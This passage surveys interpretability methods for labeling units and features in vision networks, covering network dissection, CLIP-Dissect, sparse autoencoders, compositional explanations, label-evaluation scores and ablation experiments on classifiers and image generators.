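In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) used CLIP-Dissect, a newer program that needs no marked regions. It uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, to find the word that best fits the images that activate a unit most. They ran it on four transformers, each with 12 layers of 768 units, using 113,305 images and the 20,000 most common English words.

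Early layers matched fewer than 100 different concepts, and late layers about twice as many. Colors appeared in the earliest layers, then textures, then objects, animals and plants. The order was the same as in the convolutional networks, even though a transformer can combine information from the whole image in its first layer. In the first layer of one transformer, 19 units had the label "green". Retraining the networks to classify birds or blood cells generally lowered the number of concepts.

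All the layers have the same width, and Dorszewski and colleagues kept only units that scored above their layer's average, which left roughly 310 to 330 per layer, so layer size doesn't distort this comparison. The vocabulary still affects it. The units matched 45 different color words and 449 words for objects and machines, so a layer that mostly detects colors has fewer words to match. Labels can also change with the number of images used. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* shows a unit that CLIP-Dissect labeled "python", "sculpture" or "reptiles" at different image counts.

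### Features from sparse autoencoders

Many researchers now label learned directions instead of units. They find these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network trained on the activations of one layer. It converts each list of activations into a longer list of features, most of them zero, and then approximates the original activations from the few nonzero features. Each feature adds its own direction to this approximation, so it can represent a concept that the original network spreads over many units.

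Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched such features to labeled concepts. They trained autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 features on activations from CLIP and DINOv2, a self-supervised transformer. For each concept, they compared the images that activate a feature with the images that contain the concept:

F₁ = 2 × (images in both sets) / (images in the first set + images in the second)

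Autoencoders with random weights also scored higher when they had more features. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size, a correction missing from the 2017 comparisons between networks. Groups of up to three features matched concepts better than single features did, so even these learned features often capture only part of a concept.

The number of features that best match a concept depends on the type of autoencoder. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) tested 15 concepts from photographs and online reviews. In autoencoders that use ordinary rectification, a combination of several features was the best match for 13 of the concepts. But for 12 of the 15, the best match overall was a single feature from a Top-K autoencoder, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations.

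Colin and colleagues tested autoencoder features with people instead of a list of concepts. Participants studied images that activated a feature, then clicked where they expected it to respond in a new image. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the features of a transformer trained on labeled images scored 86. Four newer general-purpose models of similar size, including CLIP and DINOv2, scored between 71 and 80. The models' scores did not correlate significantly with their ImageNet accuracy, but with six models, only a very strong correlation could have been significant. Colin and colleagues criticize network dissection for equating a feature's match to a labeled concept with its being understandable to people.

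A feature can also match a concept because it responds to something else that often appears with that concept in photographs. Klotz and colleagues checked for this with pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. A feature that represents stripes should switch on only for the striped bird. For Top-K autoencoders trained on bird photographs, the matching score kept rising up to 2,048 features, but performance on the edited pairs peaked at far fewer features and then fell sharply.

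## Does a unit's label say what the unit does?

Calling a unit a "lamp detector" suggests that it responds to lamps and that the network uses it to recognize scenes with lamps. Network dissection measures only the response, and only where the unit is most active. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, says that part of a network represents a concept if it both becomes active when the concept is present and changes the concept's role in the prediction when that part is removed or altered.

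Freiesleben finds the evidence for single units weak on both counts. The best examples from 2017 had an IoU of about 30%. In ResNet, units matched only about a quarter of the listed concepts, while up to 37 units matched "airplane".

The matches are somewhat better than these figures suggest, because the fixed size of the masks limits the IoU of many concepts and keeps the rarest below the 0.04 cut-off. The 37 airplane units are better evidence against the idea of one unit per concept, though they may respond to different parts or kinds of airplane that the list of concepts doesn't distinguish.

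### Concepts missing from the list

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) measured how often a fixed list of labels leaves a unit without one. The paper studied generators, which are networks that turn random numbers into realistic pictures. For each of 512 units in a generator that makes pictures of living rooms, five to nine people described in one or two words the image regions that activated the unit most strongly. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word.

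The program gave 154 of these 201 units a label with an IoU above 0.05. In 104 cases the label was the same word people had used, and most of the other labels were close, such as "ottoman" for "sofa". The other 47 units got no confident label. One of them responded to the white bars above and below a letterboxed picture, which weren't on the list.

Other people rated the program's 154 labels and accepted 149. The program may still have been right about the other five, because the raters saw only 20 images per unit, while the program used 1,000. One unit's top 20 images mostly highlighted sofas, but in the larger sample the unit responded mostly to ceilings.

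### Combinations of concepts

A unit may also respond to several listed concepts, but network dissection reports only the best match. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched for formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Their program starts with single concepts, adds one concept at a time, and keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU at each step.

Suppose a unit's mask covers 300 pixels, with 100 each on tennis courts, baseball fields and bullrings, and each of these concepts covers 200 pixels in total. The label "bullring" has an IoU of 100/(300 + 200 − 100), or 0.25. The formula "tennis court OR baseball field OR bullring" has an IoU of 300/600, or 0.5.

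Mu and Andreas found a similar unit among the 512 in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. Network dissection labeled it "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts, including volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts but excluding football fields, raised the IoU to 0.17. The unit apparently responds to sports fields in general, so its original label was misleading.

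The average IoU across the layer rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Some of this increase would occur for any mask, because allowing longer formulas gives the search far more candidates. Running the same search on randomly rotated units would show how much.

Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 units and their formulas. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination and that 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. One of the meaningful units had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". They concluded that it detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. The formula doesn't mention rails, so a person still had to look at the images to work out what the unit detects.

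*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that the search also isn't guaranteed to find the best formula, and offers an exact search instead. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco object that the formulas describe only a unit's highest activations. They divide the activations into several ranges and find a formula for each.

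### Are there object detectors?

A unit's strongest activations can make it look more selective than it is. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues looked at the 60 images that activated each unit most and reported that object detectors emerge in scene networks. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested that kind of evidence on AlexNet in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, using 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly.

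One unit did not activate at all for 72 of the 1,241 monarch butterflies in the collection, although it looked like an excellent monarch detector from its top 60 images. Of those images, 59 showed monarchs, but these were only 5% of the monarchs in the collection.

Gale and colleagues also looked for the threshold that best separates monarchs from everything else. They maximized the share of monarchs above the threshold minus the share of other images above it. The largest difference was 0.82, which is high, but more than 99% of the images above that threshold were not monarchs.

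Much of this contrast arises because monarchs are rare. Suppose a threshold admits 90% of the monarchs and 8% of the other images, which also gives a difference of 0.82. About 1,100 monarchs and 57,600 other images then exceed it, so 98% of the images above the threshold show something else. The unit is informative about monarchs, but its activity alone is not enough to conclude that a photograph shows one.

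The same arithmetic applies to a more favorable result. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, found that one unit's activation in a scene network could distinguish airplanes from other ImageNet objects with 85.6% accuracy. That figure gives airplanes and non-airplanes equal weight, but only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes. If the unit makes errors equally often on both groups, about 99% of the ImageNet photographs that activate it above its threshold would not show an airplane.

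Gale and colleagues also examined the units with the highest IoU for "bus" in three networks. None had buses in 75% of its top images, and for one the share was zero. This test is stricter than network dissection, somewhat unfairly, because ImageNet names only one object per photograph. A unit that correctly locates a bus in a photograph labeled as something else gets no credit. Gale and colleagues accept that how selective a unit must be to count as a "detector" is a matter of terminology, but their results still show that most of these units are less selective than the word suggests.

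### Testing a label with new pictures

If a label is right, new pictures of the labeled concept should activate the unit. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) used this idea to compare programs that describe units in words. They gave each label to an image generator and compared the unit's responses to the generated pictures with its responses to a control set of ordinary photographs.

One of Kopf and colleagues' scores, AUC, is the share of pairs in which the generated picture activates the unit more than the control photograph. Random labels should score about 0.5. They checked the score on output units, whose correct label is the name of their class. In four networks, correct labels averaged 0.98 to 0.99 and random labels averaged 0.44 to 0.49.

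They then tested three programs on 50 units from a late layer of each of six networks. CLIP-Dissect averaged between 0.78 and 0.95, INVERT between 0.73 and 0.96, and MILAN between 0.44 and 0.65, which is close to chance. INVERT had an advantage because it chooses labels by their AUC. MILAN often produces descriptions such as "white areas", which put it at a disadvantage because they are hard for an image generator to draw. In a ResNet-18, labels for lower layers generally scored worse.

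However, testing a label on pictures generated from it does not show whether the label is too narrow. If a unit responds to all dogs and a program labels it "poodle", every generated picture will show a poodle and activate the unit, so the label will score well.

### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, examined this problem for 18 scores. Their first example is a unit that responds to pets. They use six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active for the dogs and the cat.

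| Label | Share of active images that fit the label | Share of fitting images that activate the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

People who look only at a unit's top images can judge only the first column, where "animal" scores as well as "pet". This weakens the 2017 human check of network dissection, because raters saw the 15 top images for each unit and could easily have accepted labels that were too broad. The second column can't rule out labels that are too narrow, since "dog" and "cat" score as well as "pet". Only IoU is highest for "pet", the right label.

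Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests. In one, they randomly deleted half the labels of a unit's correct concept, which makes the concept too narrow. In the other, they doubled the number of labels by adding random ones, which makes it too broad. A useful score should fall in both tests, and they required this for more than 90% of units.

Only five of the 18 scores passed, including IoU. Adding labels never lowered the share of active images that fit the label. Deleting labels lowered CoSy's two scores, AUC and a difference between average activations, for only 53% and 60% of units, respectively.

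They also measured how well each score separates correct labels from incorrect ones, using units whose function they knew. On a scale where 1 is perfect, IoU scored 0.81 and the share of active images that fit the label scored 0.67. The ordinary correlation between a unit's activations and the presence of the concept scored highest, at 0.88. Correlation uses the value of every activation, whereas IoU uses only whether each activation is above a threshold.

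This is good support for Bau and colleagues' choice of IoU in 2017, but not for their 0.04 cut-off. Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing their tests as necessary but not sufficient. A score can pass both tests and still not reveal that the right concept is missing from the list.

### Do selective units matter?

A unit's label can be correct even if the network doesn't need the unit. Mu and Andreas found an indirect connection between label fit and accuracy in their scene network, which was more accurate on images that activated units with well-matched labels (a correlation of 0.31). In a model that judges whether one sentence contradicts another, the correlation was −0.60, and the units that were easiest to describe often responded to shortcuts, such as the word "sleeping".

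Ablation tests the connection more directly. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, set one unit's output to zero for every image and measured how much the network's performance suffered. They compared the damage with the unit's class selectivity:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5.

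Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units are especially important by removing units from trained networks. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Selective units also showed no special importance in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The researchers concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading.

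A high value on the class selectivity index used by Morcos and colleagues does little to distinguish a unit from others. Gale and colleagues found that 1,487 of the 2,239 units they tested in AlexNet's seventh layer had a selectivity above 0.9. The index also measures selectivity for classes rather than for the concepts used in network dissection. A unit that responds to wheels may help the network recognize cars, buses and bicycles, which gives it low class selectivity even if it matches "wheel" well. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured selectivity for features such as wheels.

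### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure of a unit's importance. They removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

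Morcos and colleagues could miss such effects because, with 365 classes of equal size, a loss of 23 points on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 23/365, or 0.06 points.

For more than half of the units in the fifth layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Each class had only 200 test images, so the largest drop among 365 classes could be large partly by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the ablations on a randomly rotated version of the layer. Removing a random direction lowered accuracy on its worst-affected class less than removing a unit did, so chance can't explain the whole effect.

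Freiesleben was not convinced, noting that the typical loss was around 8% and that the waterfall unit was an extreme case. Freiesleben also expects that removing all 37 airplane units from ResNet would hardly affect how well it recognizes airplanes. Zhou and colleagues' results for groups of units make that less likely. When they removed the units whose loss hurt a class most, one after another, accuracy for that class fell by about 28 points after five units and more than 40 after ten. Removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

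None of this shows that a unit's label predicts its effect. Removing units with a higher IoU tended to do more damage to the worst-affected class, but the relationship was weaker than for class selectivity.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict which class would lose the most accuracy when a unit was removed, based on the unit's IoU with every concept on the list. On units from two new networks, it was right 38.7% of the time. This is far better than guessing among 365 classes and shows that concept matches contain information about a unit's role. But the classifier used the whole list of scores, so the result is weaker evidence about the single label that network dissection reports.

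### Removing the units behind "ski resort"

In 2020, Bau and colleagues ran a larger version of this experiment on a VGG-16 trained on scenes. When labeling units, they built each unit's mask from its top 1% of activations instead of its top 0.5%. They also replaced the human annotations with a segmentation model, a separate network that marks the objects, parts, materials and colors in a photograph.

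The segmentation model can label any number of new images, but it makes mistakes. Its average IoU was 23.4% for objects and 28.8% for parts, so agreement with its labels is weaker evidence than agreement with human annotations. The new scores are also not comparable with those from 2017, because the masks are larger.

For each class, Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt accuracy on the training images. They then removed groups of units and tested the network on new images. The table shows the results for ski resorts, in percent:

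| Units removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| The 4 most important | 64.0 | Not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| The 492 least important | 77.7 | 2.1 |
| Chance | 50 | 0.27 |

The middle column weights ski resorts and other scenes equally, so a network that never classifies a scene as a ski resort scores 50%. If the network rarely mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, then it recognized about 63%, 28% and 7% of ski resorts in the first three cases.

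Other classes showed the same pattern as ski resorts. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced its score to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 instead lowered the score by only 3.6 points. A few units in this layer therefore contribute most of the evidence for any one class. The 20 units did not look important just by luck, because the ranking and the test used different sets of images.

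### Chosen by effect, not by label

The four most important units for recognizing ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Bau and colleagues chose these units by how much removing them hurt the network's accuracy on ski resorts, and looked at the labels afterward. The labels seem to explain the result, though this is partly a judgment by eye, because many outdoor labels would have seemed reasonable for a ski resort.

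A direct test would instead start from the labels. Researchers would choose units that match "snow", predict which classes the network would recognize less accurately without them, and compare the loss of accuracy with that from removing equally active units with unrelated labels. Bau and colleagues report that units important to many classes had higher IoU scores, while those important to one class or none were harder to interpret. This links how well a unit matches its label to its general importance, but doesn't show that the label predicts which classes depend on the unit.

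Their study of adversarial attacks also offers some support. They made tiny changes to a photograph of a ski resort so that the network classified it as a bedroom. The units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and those for beds, heads and sofas became more active. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those that ablation had identified as important to the original and new classes. Unlike ablation, which sets units' values directly, the attacks changed the units only by changing the image.

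### The network without the unit

Ablation has the same weakness as removing pixels, because it may put the network in a state that never occurs with ordinary images. Morcos and colleagues warned that fixing a unit at an unlikely value could damage performance for that reason alone.

They compared two replacement values on networks trained on CIFAR-10. Setting units to their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero. One possible reason is that rectification makes zero a common value. Gale and colleagues' monarch unit, for example, was at zero for more than 80% of the photographs. A unit fixed at its average is slightly active for every image, which may differ more from the input that the layers above usually receive.

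Zero is therefore a reasonable choice for one unit, but it could still be unusual for 20 particular units to be at zero together. For example, a ski-resort photograph in which no unit responds to snow, trees or mountains would be unusual. Bau and colleagues did not retrain the network after removing units, so their results apply only to the original network. They don't show whether the upper layers could learn to recognize ski resorts from the remaining 492 units.

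### Trees and doors in generated pictures

The experiments on image generators come closer to testing the labels. A generator's units are active before the picture exists, whereas a classifier's units respond to an existing picture, so switching off a unit in a generator can change what appears.

Bau and colleagues (2020) studied a generator of church exteriors and selected the 20 units in one layer with the highest IoU for "tree". Removing them reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% across 10,000 generated pictures. The buildings stayed, and parts of walls that trees had hidden became visible. Since the researchers chose these units by label, the result supports the label "tree" much more directly than the ski-resort experiment supports "snow". Nearly half of the tree pixels remained, though, so other units must also help draw trees.

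They also set the 20 units that best matched "door" to a high value at one place in the picture. On a building, a door usually appeared, in a size and style that suited the wall. In the sky or on a tree, almost nothing happened. The label "door" doesn't show that the same units can produce different doors, or none, depending on what surrounds that place in the picture.

In 2018, Bau and colleagues had searched for the units with the greatest effect on an object, whatever their IoU. They measured the effect on object c as

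effect = (average area of c with the units forced on) − (average area of c with the units off)

and divided it by the object's usual area so that they could compare rare and common objects. In generated conference rooms, switching off 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows. Tables and chairs became smaller or fewer but rarely disappeared. Windows were also much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned to treat some objects as essential to a scene.

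All these measurements rely on a segmentation model to find the trees, doors and chairs, and it can mislabel unusual pictures. It detected sky, ground and buildings in distorted bedrooms from an older generator. Such errors are probably less of a problem for the church pictures, which still looked realistic after the researchers removed the tree units.

In one experiment, Bau and colleagues chose units without using the segmentation model or the list of concepts. They looked at the ten pictures that activated each unit most and picked out 20 units associated with visible flaws, which took about ten minutes. They then generated 10,000 pictures that strongly activated these units and switched the units off. A standard measure of the distance between generated pictures and real photographs fell from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. People preferred the repaired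 pictures to the originals 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the random units.
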